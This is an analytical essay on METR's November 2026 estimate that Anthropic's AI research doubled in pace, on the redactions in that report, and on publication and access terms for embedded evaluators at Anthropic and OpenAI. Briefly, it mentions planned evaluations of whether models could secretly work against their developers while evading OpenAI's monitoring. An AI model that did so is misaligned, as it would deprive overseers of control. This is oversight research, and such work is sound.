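In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI models about twice as fast as before, mostly because its researchers now used AI so heavily. This matters for safety because a company that uses AI to build better AI faster could reach dangerous capabilities before anyone has prepared for them. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers get the conclusion without it.

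### What METR was able to see

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, just over 11 weeks. It used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The Hugging Face investigators, by comparison, had six days at OpenAI's offices. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

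According to METR's summary, reproduced in the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and graded answers, and records of how efficiently it had trained its models and how much computing power it had used. METR also saw headcounts, staff surveys, the volume of code written, spending on AI agents and forecasts for a future model. The interviews excluded some particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic refused a few requests for information.

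METR worked only from these records and conversations. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. Anthropic therefore measured those models' scores itself, and two of its researchers spent a lot of time collecting and analysing data for METR. They were probably the best people for the job, but METR depended on Anthropic for much of its raw material and some of the explanation of it.

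METR alone decided on its methods and conclusions. It submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information from it. The terms METR had published in October allowed it to tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material.

### How the benchmark index works

The main public evidence is a rise in AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI designed the index to combine many benchmarks into one number. No single benchmark can track progress for long, because early models get nearly everything wrong on a hard test and models soon get nearly everything right on an easy one.

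The method resembles Arena's ratings, with benchmarks in place of rival models. Each model has a capability, C, and each benchmark has a difficulty, D. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a is a measure of how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If a is 0.1, a model 10 points above the difficulty should score 73%, and one 40 points above it 98%. The fitted values allow comparisons between models that took mostly different tests.

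METR estimated that Anthropic's models improved on this scale 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's finding that Anthropic had made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before.

The estimate depends heavily on models that the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times when it released Haiku 5.5. METR got a higher figure because it added newer unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

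Those models help to distinguish a lasting acceleration from a single jump. Suppose again that the normal pace is 10 points a year. A one-time gain of nine extra points and a lasting acceleration to 19 points a year would both raise the index by 19 points in the first year. In the second year, the index would rise by 10 points after a one-time jump but by 19 if the faster pace had lasted. thezvi thinks someone looking only at public models could still argue for a single jump, at Claude Mythos in April 2026, but that this argument fails once the later internal models are included. METR also considered a lasting change more plausible because of those models.

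### Why the estimate could be 1.1 or 2.9

METR tried several ways of analysing the data, and the choice made a large difference.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Range across alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
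| METR's overall judgement, using all its evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. According to Brinsa, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and leaves out the uncertainty from choosing which models to include. A different choice of models gives 1.4, which falls outside the interval.

The widest range of estimates comes from different assumptions about how difficult tasks are. Nobody can directly measure whether the step from a hard test to a very hard one is as big as the step from an easy test to a hard one. If the hardest tests are close together on the index, recent models have gained few points by mastering them, and the acceleration nearly disappears. If those tests are far apart, the same results could mean that progress has almost tripled in speed. METR said that most of these alternatives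 fit the data about equally well, so better statistics alone would not show which one is right.

Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4: that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other developers. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an outside analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, had raised nearly the opposite suspicion, that Anthropic might tune its models more heavily to its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its index compared with Epoch's independent tests. Outsiders can investigate this for a released model by running new tests on it, but not for Models 2 to 4.

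The ratio also depends on the earlier pace. METR acknowledged that Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025. If the normal pace was 12 points a year instead of 10, a rise of 19 points is an acceleration of only about 1.6 times. METR also said its estimate might be too low, because some growth rates seemed to have increased again recently and the index had sometimes understated how much more useful new models were in practice.

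The index mainly measures tasks with checkable answers, so METR limited its conclusion to "well-specified tasks". A model might get much better at writing programs to a specification without improving as much at deciding which programs are worth writing.

The published figures make some acceleration likely but do not establish a doubling. METR's estimate of about a twofold acceleration also reflects evidence it could not publish.

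### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

An index can show that progress sped up but not why. METR was confident that the cause was not faster growth in the computing power used for training. It estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. It thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher there thought hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up.

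The most striking number in the report comes from informal Slack polls, in which Anthropic staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. They voted by adding emoji to a message, and Infobae reports that METR considered the answers very weak evidence. METR had reason to be sceptical, since the programmers in its 2025 experiment believed that AI had made them faster when it had made them slower.

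Even if the staff were right, a twelvefold gain for individuals would fit with a doubling for the company. Suppose that half of the time needed to develop a model goes on work that AI makes 12 times faster, and the other half on waiting for training runs that AI can't shorten. The whole process would then become

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.8

times faster. Researchers might also spend the time they save on experiments that turn out to be useless.

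Outsiders had already tried to estimate the effect of AI from Anthropic's public information and got quite different answers. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gave a low-confidence guess that AI made Anthropic's staff about 1.55 times as productive. It calculated that even a fourfold productivity gain would speed up AI progress by only about 1.75 times.

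In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, analyzed Anthropic's statement that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. His conclusion assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before AI wrote most of it, and some of his METR colleagues disagreed with him. Readers could not tell from either estimate whether progress at the company had doubled, so the internal data were valuable.

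### What readers can check for themselves

METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It also described important redactions where they occurred in the text, though it warned that some were hard to describe clearly without revealing the redacted information. The disclosed evidence supports some of the main claims much better than others.

| Claim | What an outsider has to go on | Basis for belief |
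|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's newest public models are well ahead of its earlier ones | The models and public benchmarks | Outsiders can repeat the tests |
| The index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 | The estimate, its interval and the alternatives, but no access to the newest models | Partly disclosed data |
| Staff feel about 12 times as productive | Averages from informal polls | Partly disclosed data |
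| Faster growth in computing power was not the cause | No reliable public figures for recent models | METR's word |
| AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration | A general account of the reasoning, with some of the evidence missing | METR's word |
| No major obstacle is likely to stop progress in the next 12 months | The conclusion, but not the analysis behind it | METR's word |

The claims that matter most for policy are the hardest to check. If hiring had caused the acceleration, it would probably fade as the company ran out of people to hire, whereas if AI caused it, each new model might speed up work on the next. METR looked for obstacles to this, such as shortages of data, computing power or ideas for better methods, and saw no evidence of a significant one. But its understanding changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it was not confident in its conclusion.

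METR said that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", as quoted by Brinsa. This required a broader kind of trust than the Hugging Face case, where readers mainly had to trust METR and Redwood to find and count the falsified entries correctly. Much of the hidden evidence at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Even a reader who is certain that METR is honest could wonder whether another team with the same documents would have settled on 1.4.

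The report gives a doubling as the opinion of most of the METR staff who worked on the project, and METR acknowledged considerable uncertainty and disagreement among them. METR was right to disclose this, because writing only "METR concludes" would have implied more agreement than there was.

METR explained that a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research usually gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, and because progress depends on computing power as well as on researchers. Most of the team nevertheless came to believe that progress had roughly doubled. Their conclusion is more persuasive because they changed their minds after seeing the evidence, though they had spent 11 weeks discussing that evidence with Anthropic's staff.

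thezvi reads the report as implying that the hidden case is stronger than the published one. That is plausible, since METR called the removed evidence the most informative. But evidence can be informative without all pointing the same way, and METR's description of it as ambiguous suggests that readers should not treat the redactions as extra proof. He was also less surprised by the result than METR was, and had already concluded from the companies' public statements that AI research was speeding up.

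### The public and private versions of the August report

The same day, METR published a review of Anthropic's own statements about the pace of its research. Anthropic's risk report had come out on 14 August and covered the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR compared the public version of the report with a private one.

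| Source | How much AI had sped up Anthropic's research |
|---|---|
| Public version | Significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Private version | A central estimate just below 2, more likely too high than too low, though "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" |
| METR's calculation from one indicator in the private version | 1.97 times |

The public wording was literally compatible with 1.97, which is less than two. But a reader would naturally take it to mean that the company was comfortably below a doubling, or at least sure it was below that. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) similarly reported that Anthropic did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". It concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, as quoted in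 KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

A rough calculation shows how much the public version left out, and why "not yet by a factor of 2" would be a poor summary. If the error in the estimate of 1.97 follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, the chance that the true figure was above 2 is about 46%. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but even if the best guess is lowered to 1.8, the chance is about 25%.

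Anthropic's safety policy also treats a doubling of the pace of progress as a "dramatic acceleration", so a public statement that the company had not reached two implied that it had not crossed this threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

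Anthropic can hardly claim that the difference between the two versions protected a trade secret. It had the right to redact METR's review but let the private wording become public in November. The information may have become less sensitive in three months, but the admission that the company might have exceeded two reveals nothing about how it trains its models.

METR nonetheless agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. This is compatible with its criticism, because a company can develop AI twice as fast as before while its current models are still too weak or too well controlled to cause a catastrophe. Acceleration is dangerous mostly because of later models and the shorter time to prepare for them. In May, METR had likewise agreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's February report but found the evidence inadequate. This time it also found that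 Anthropic had given the public a less candid account than the one it had written for private use.

### Would the missing evidence help competitors?

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for the company's safety policy, defended the redactions in a statement on the day METR published. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries it in full. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that revealing "exactly what is driving the speedup" would expose commercially sensitive information and could give other developers a roadmap for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR.

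McCandlish's agreement with METR gives its estimate some credibility, because the estimate made the August report look bad and he could have disputed it. But both sides relied on the same internal data, so his agreement is not independent confirmation. If Anthropic's benchmark scores contain a mistake, both could have reached the same wrong answer.

His argument is convincing for some of the data METR saw, but in many cases Anthropic could have released a less precise version. The table covers kinds of evidence METR examined, and Anthropic did not necessarily remove all of them.

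| Evidence | How it could help a competitor | A less revealing version |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency gains in each type of training | Shows which research has paid off | A broad range for all training combined |
| Computing power used for each type of training | Shows how to divide a budget | Whether total growth sped up, slowed down or stayed the same |
| Credit for progress, by employee | Shows whom to recruit | Rough growth in the number of researchers |
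| Interviews about the causes of the speed-up | May reveal particular methods | How many interviewees thought AI was the main cause |
| Analysis of possible obstacles | Shows which problems Anthropic has solved | METR's confidence that each kind of obstacle is absent |

METR disclosed that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration, without revealing to competitors how much Anthropic used. A similarly vague statement about training efficiency would have let readers judge whether better methods alone could explain the faster progress.

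Even a vague statement can reveal too much. If METR wrote that one type of training had improved enormously while another had barely changed, a competitor would know which one to pursue. Knowing that an approach works can help almost as much as knowing the details, because it saves others from spending months on the alternatives. The analysis of obstacles is therefore the hardest part to release safely, although it is also one of the parts the public most needs.

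McCandlish's defence is weaker for the size of the acceleration. He wanted to hide what was driving it, but NDTV reports that the redactions also limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates of the acceleration itself. A more precise figure for the overall pace might alarm a competitor or encourage it to work harder, but it wouldn't reveal how to catch up. Anthropic would have a better case for withholding those estimates if they were broken down by type of training.

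Safety and commercial concerns would also lead to the same redactions, so outsiders can't tell which the company acted on. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry in September to slow down, and withholding details that could help others speed up would be consistent with that call. But lawmakers deciding whether to require a slowdown need to know how fast companies are moving and why. thezvi would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of having the report, and supported the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

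Congress, or a second evaluator sworn to secrecy, could read METR's full report without revealing anything to competitors. They could not verify Anthropic's raw data from the report, but they could say whether the withheld evidence supported a doubling or was equally consistent with a much smaller acceleration. Since the report already exists, this review would take days or weeks rather than another 11-week investigation.

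### The stock-market listing and Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic was preparing its initial public offering when METR published its assessment. The Associated Press story carried by KSL reported that the offering was planned for later in November and could be the largest ever. METR's headline finding could have helped Anthropic, because investors might be attracted to a company that had doubled its pace of development.

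The finding could also have hurt Anthropic, because it made the company's August statement look evasive and gave governments a reason to regulate AI development more strictly. A drug company clearly benefits when a trial finds its drug effective, but Anthropic's interest in this result was mixed, so readers have no simple reason to suspect the figure is too high or too low. McCandlish said Anthropic had begun arranging the work earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating.

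METR also had the mixed incentives described earlier, from its donors and from its need for access. It now had more access to lose, because Anthropic had agreed to let METR staff work inside the company. Its criticism of the August report suggests that this need did not stop it from publishing an unwelcome finding.

Ajeya Cotra of METR, who described the investigation as her colleagues' work, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold, as quoted by thezvi. Anthropic gave a more limited answer on 10 November, five days after METR's report, in its amended S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares. It said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, but based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

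Whether current models had already crossed the threshold depends partly on what counts towards it. If Anthropic's overall pace has doubled, the increase equals 100% of the old pace. If AI accounts for 80% of that increase, AI alone has made progress

1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8

times as fast, which is still short of two. The overall pace would have to reach 2.25 times the old one before AI's share amounted to a doubling. METR would not be surprised by a figure of 3, so that is possible too. Cotra's reading and Anthropic's more cautious one can both fit the published numbers.

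The filing makes METR's general finding more credible, because a company can face lawsuits if it misleads investors in one. But lawyers encourage companies to disclose any risk that might lead to a lawsuit, so Anthropic had a reason to declare the threshold met even if it was unsure. Anthropic was also relying partly on its expectations, so the filing supports METR's concern about where AI research is heading more than METR's estimate that the pace had already doubled by October.

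## Who decides what an evaluator may publish

Anthropic could remove so much from METR's November assessment because METR had given it a broad right to redact in return for access. In September and October 2026, evaluators were negotiating the terms of even closer access. Embedded evaluators are outside evaluators whose staff work inside a developer, with access close to an employee's. They learn more than those who test a model from outside, so the developer has more to fear from what they publish.

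### The promises of September 2026

In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic's own reports ran to hundreds of pages, but that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). He therefore wanted outsiders such as METR to have desks, badges, company laptops and the same sort of permissions as Anthropic's internal risk teams. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that these outsiders would publish without Anthropic's editorial control, and that the company could remove sensitive information but not findings that were merely unfavourable.

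*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposal allowed redaction of information that was security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive, or confidential to a third party. "Commercially sensitive" is the loosest of these categories. A company can lose customers over evidence of a safety failure, so a lawyer could argue that such evidence qualifies. Amodei's ban on removing unfavourable findings is meant to prevent this, but whether a redaction breaks the ban depends on the company's motive, which outsiders can't see.

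Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access" the same day. Within days OpenAI added that assessors should have "editorial independence" and control their findings, while developers should protect sensitive information. It also said that developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing, and disclose methods and conflicts of interest.

In late September, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Independent evaluation was one of the accord's four safety measures. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it didn't specify how the evaluations should work, so a company could comply by hiring an evaluator and still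 require approval of every line of the report.

### What the companies asked for in private

On 13 October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had been seeking significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Its two anonymous sources said that on 5 October both companies still wanted strict editorial control. By 8 October Anthropic seemed to have softened its position in some of the talks. Reuters had also seen an existing contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

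Anthropic replied that the anonymous account did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. But it confirmed that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while the two sides got to know each other, so the account was at least partly right.

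OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It described its standard practice as redacting confidential information and letting evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. That description doesn't fit an exercise that had ended two months earlier, in which one researcher from METR and one from Redwood tested OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions, though CNA reports that they expected more openness in future.

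Evaluators set out their minimum conditions in a public letter in September, which more than 200 researchers signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The signatories demanded independent control of findings, broad access to the companies, and protection from retaliation. Charnock and colleagues also cite minimum conditions from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, in support of full editorial control, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and a ban on payments that depend on the result.

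Protection from retaliation matters even to an evaluator with full control of its text. The Hugging Face investigation showed that an evaluator may soften a report in the hope of being invited back. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". A contract that guaranteed access for a fixed period, whatever the evaluator wrote, would give it less reason to soften its report.

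### Whether evaluators could carry secrets to rivals

The developers' main worry was that embedded staff would take proprietary information to competitors. This is reasonable, since one evaluator may work with several rival developers. METR, for example, has worked with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon. Someone who spends months in an office overhears conversations and sees work unrelated to the assessment. They also learn which research directions have failed, and they still know this after they leave.

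METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached no sensitive information. METR (2026) says it also guards against leaks by its own staff: only the researchers working on a model's evaluation can see that model's replies, and new employees practise deflecting sensitive questions in mock conversations.

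One of Reuters' sources described two further measures under discussion. Evaluators embedded at one company could not work at another at the same time, and company employees would watch them work. Charnock and colleagues add vetting, activity logs, limits on what evaluators may take out of the building, and a waiting period before an evaluator may join a competitor. They point out that the developer's own employees can often move straight to a rival, so an evaluator under these restrictions might pose less risk than an employee.

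A waiting period makes it harder to recruit from a small pool of experts, and an employee is less likely to criticise the company with a colleague listening. But these measures directly address the danger that an evaluator will help a rival. Control over publication does little to prevent this, because an evaluator who wanted to help a rival would do it in a private conversation, not in a public report. Reviewing the text can prevent a secret from being published by accident, but the developer needs only the power to remove the secret to do that.

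The same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. A person with experience of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. Developers also worry that courts can sometimes demand what an outside reviewer has written. Charnock and colleagues cite the American bank Capital One, which a federal court ordered to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control, so a frank report on OpenAI's safeguards could end up as evidence.

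### Anthropic's three levels of evaluator

On 15 October, two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced its terms with METR and a system of three levels.

| Level | Access | Publication | Evaluator named |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can publicly challenge redactions | None |
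| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second level | METR |

Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the missing text. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. UA.News reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

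NDTV and CNA describe the restricted categories differently. NDTV reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the design of the network) are "off limits" to METR. CNA lists nearly the same categories as information Anthropic can redact, but includes only "certain" details of the architecture. The difference matters because METR can judge a redaction only if it has read what was removed.

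Details of a model's architecture can be essential to a finding about risk, though customer data seldom will be. For example, one statement on METR's assurance checklist concerned hidden computation between the visible pieces of a model's reasoning. An evaluator that can't examine the architecture has to take the developer's word on this, even if it can publish freely.

METR's terms are largely consistent with Amodei's promise, but those at the first level aren't. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review. Anthropic has a fair reason to be cautious with a new evaluator, which might not know what is dangerous or secret. But it could address that by removing the dangerous or secret passages, whereas requiring approval of the whole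 text also gives it power over the conclusions.

Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. SecureBio therefore has a reason to please Anthropic while judging its work, much as if its payment depended on the result. Anthropic could reduce this problem by announcing in advance what an evaluator must do to earn more access and wider publication rights, such as handling confidential files without a leak.

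Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, is also working with Anthropic. Anthropic named Faculty its first embedded evaluator in September, before settling what Faculty could see or how it would report. Anthropic says its partnerships other than the one with METR are at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

### METR's principles of 14 October

The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR published principles for its work with AI companies. It proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication of assessments, and openness about redactions and limits on access, according to NDTV.

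Each of these addresses a weakness in METR's earlier work: the single staff interview behind its 2025 review of Anthropic, the harsh review that came out months after the model went on sale, and the redactions at OpenAI that it could not disclose.

Under the principles, developers may redact some information, but readers should be able to learn about the redactions. METR's November assessment of Anthropic shows the limits of this modest requirement, since readers knew that most of the best evidence was missing but couldn't judge it. METR said its work as an embedded evaluator would "openly describe the scope, access, and other limitations". Those descriptions will help readers decide how far to trust METR, but they can't replace evidence that Anthropic has removed.

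### OpenAI's terms in November

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo disclosed the most about its terms. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports on whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. These terms, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, are close to the "editorial independence" that OpenAI had promised, and much better than the contract excerpts described earlier, which required written approval of any publication. But "confidential information" is far broader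 than customer data or model architecture, and could cover nearly everything Apollo sees.

Apollo also accepted an unusual rule that it can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule keeps office rumours and honest mistakes out of the report. However, interviews are most useful when an employee contradicts the official account, and a company is least likely to confirm those statements.

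Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week, and the logs for that week no longer exist. OpenAI declines to confirm the engineer's account. Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something relevant to monitoring, which should make readers suspicious, but they won't learn what the engineer said.

OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can talk to. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who approached Apollo with a complaint about management would have to do so with management's knowledge. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships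 over time.

The other three agreements differ widely. Transluce has about six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which restricts its findings as well as the evidence for them. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers but will publish some of its findings. thezvi compares this arrangement to contract work.

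METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this review was narrower than METR's own proposal for assessing alignment. A broader test of OpenAI's monitoring still depended on the two sides agreeing on its scope.

Critics objected more to evaluators' limited access than to the publication terms. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones reported that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the research team. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired in October called the agreements a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that he saw evaluators negotiate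 over small improvements in access and asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" The three researchers have a grievance against the company, but they also had first-hand knowledge.

The criticism is right about Altman's promise, because few employees need permission to speak to most of their colleagues. OpenAI instead linked the programme to the White House accord, under which it had agreed to "independent assessments of our safety controls", as quoted by ITPro. The accord set no minimum for access or publication, so OpenAI has probably met that commitment.

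### What each kind of clause lets a reader infer

Publication clauses come in four main kinds, and a contract can combine them.

| Clause | Example | What a reader can infer | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of the full text | First-level evaluators at Anthropic | The developer accepted every sentence | Whether the draft was harsher, or whether the developer blocked other reports |
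| A time-limited check for errors and confidential facts | The pymetrics audit, with 30 days for review | The conclusions are the evaluator's, and the developer couldn't stall indefinitely | Which facts came out, unless the evaluator lists them |
| Redaction within listed categories | METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Anything removed should fit a category on the list | Whether the developer stretched a category |
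| Notice without approval | METR's Frontier Risk Report, with a week's notice | The final wording is the evaluator's | What the developer withheld earlier, and whether the evaluator softened the text to keep access |

Approval lets a developer block a report or change it, and these two powers affect readers differently. In the earlier example of 1,000 systems, honest evaluators wrote 780 favourable reports, 60 of them about flawed systems, and 220 unfavourable ones, 140 of them about flawed systems. If developers can block reports but not change them, and they block all 220 unfavourable ones, the same 780 favourable reports are published. Readers lose the unfavourable reports but can trust the favourable ones as much as before, because the chance that a system with a favourable report is flawed stays at 7.7%.

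Now suppose that developers use their power of approval to get a quarter of the unfavourable reports reworded until they sound favourable. That adds 55 reports, 35 of them about flawed systems, and the chance of a flaw becomes

(60 + 35) / (780 + 55) ≈ 11%

If developers get half of them reworded, it is about 15%. The power to block a report leads to rewording, because an evaluator that has worked for months would usually rather publish a milder report than none. Readers should therefore be wary of a favourable report that needed the developer's approval, even if the developer never edited it.

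A developer whose approval is required can block a report by not answering. If the developer instead has a fixed period to check the report for confidential facts, the evaluator can publish when that period ends. But the contract's definition of "confidential" determines what the developer can remove. If the definition covers everything the evaluator learned, the developer can remove any finding and describe this as a routine check.

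Lists of categories have the same weakness if one entry is as broad as "commercially sensitive". They work best when the evaluator can publicly dispute a redaction, as METR can with Anthropic. Anthropic then has a reason not to redact more than it is entitled to, because METR could tell readers that a removed passage contained no architectural detail.

An evaluator has the most freedom over its final text when the developer gets notice before publication but its approval isn't required. Even then, the developer may have restricted the content earlier. The four companies in the Frontier Risk Report decided which non-public facts METR could use before they received the draft.

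Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at GovAI, a research institute, argue that the evaluator should have full editorial control, subject only to narrow redaction rights for the developer. They want detailed public reports at least every three months, a statement of whether redactions affect the conclusions, and a published response from the developer on which recommendations it will adopt. They accept that secret reviews could still lead to improvements inside a company, but outsiders could not press it to fix serious problems. Announcing only that a review took place might be worse in one respect, because people could take participation to mean that the review found no problems.

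The best objection to Charnock and colleagues' proposal is that embedded evaluation is voluntary. A developer that fears a damaging report can refuse to take part, and one that agrees takes on legal and reputational risks that its rivals avoid. Charnock and colleagues concede that an exit clause, which lets a developer block the findings, might persuade more companies to join. They still recommend guarantees against blocking. They also describe a compromise in which a developer that blocks the findings must still let the public know the purpose and dates of the review.

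That compromise would keep much of the pressure on developers, because a missing report looks far worse when readers know that an evaluation took place. A developer whose system is sound apart from a minor embarrassment would then often do better to publish the report than to leave readers guessing.

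## Standards for reports and grades for evaluators

Developers and evaluators have mostly negotiated these terms one agreement at a time, so the reports are hard to compare. Since 2025, evaluators, developers and governments have published guidance on what a report should contain. Others have proposed grading audits, licensing evaluators and changing who pays them.

### STREAM and AEF-1

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out a checklist for reports on tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. The checklist has 28 items, but some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so 22 or 23 apply to a typical test. Most items deal with the test itself: what threat it is relevant to, how many questions it has, who graded the answers, which version of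 the model took it, and how well people did on it.

The items on interpretation are more unusual. A report should include what evidence would disprove its conclusion, a prediction of how models will perform in the near future, and how long staff had to interpret the results before release. It should also describe notable disagreements, as METR did in November when it disclosed that its team disagreed about whether Anthropic's pace had doubled.

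If a detail is too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues want the developer to show it to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and print that party's statement in the report. They stress that the STREAM standard covers the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the test. Outsiders can also use STREAM to grade reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard, which did not yet exist when they were written.

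STREAM has no item on who paid for a test or who approved the text. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, deals more with the relationship between evaluator and developer. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a set of minimum conditions for a particular evaluation. The evaluator needs enough access, computing power and time, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of results.

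SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, has published an account of how it applies the standard. It discloses its funding, refuses any payment that depends on the results, and tells readers if its access was too limited. Developers see each report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they can't remove a finding because it is unfavourable. SecureBio also states whether redactions materially affect its conclusions.

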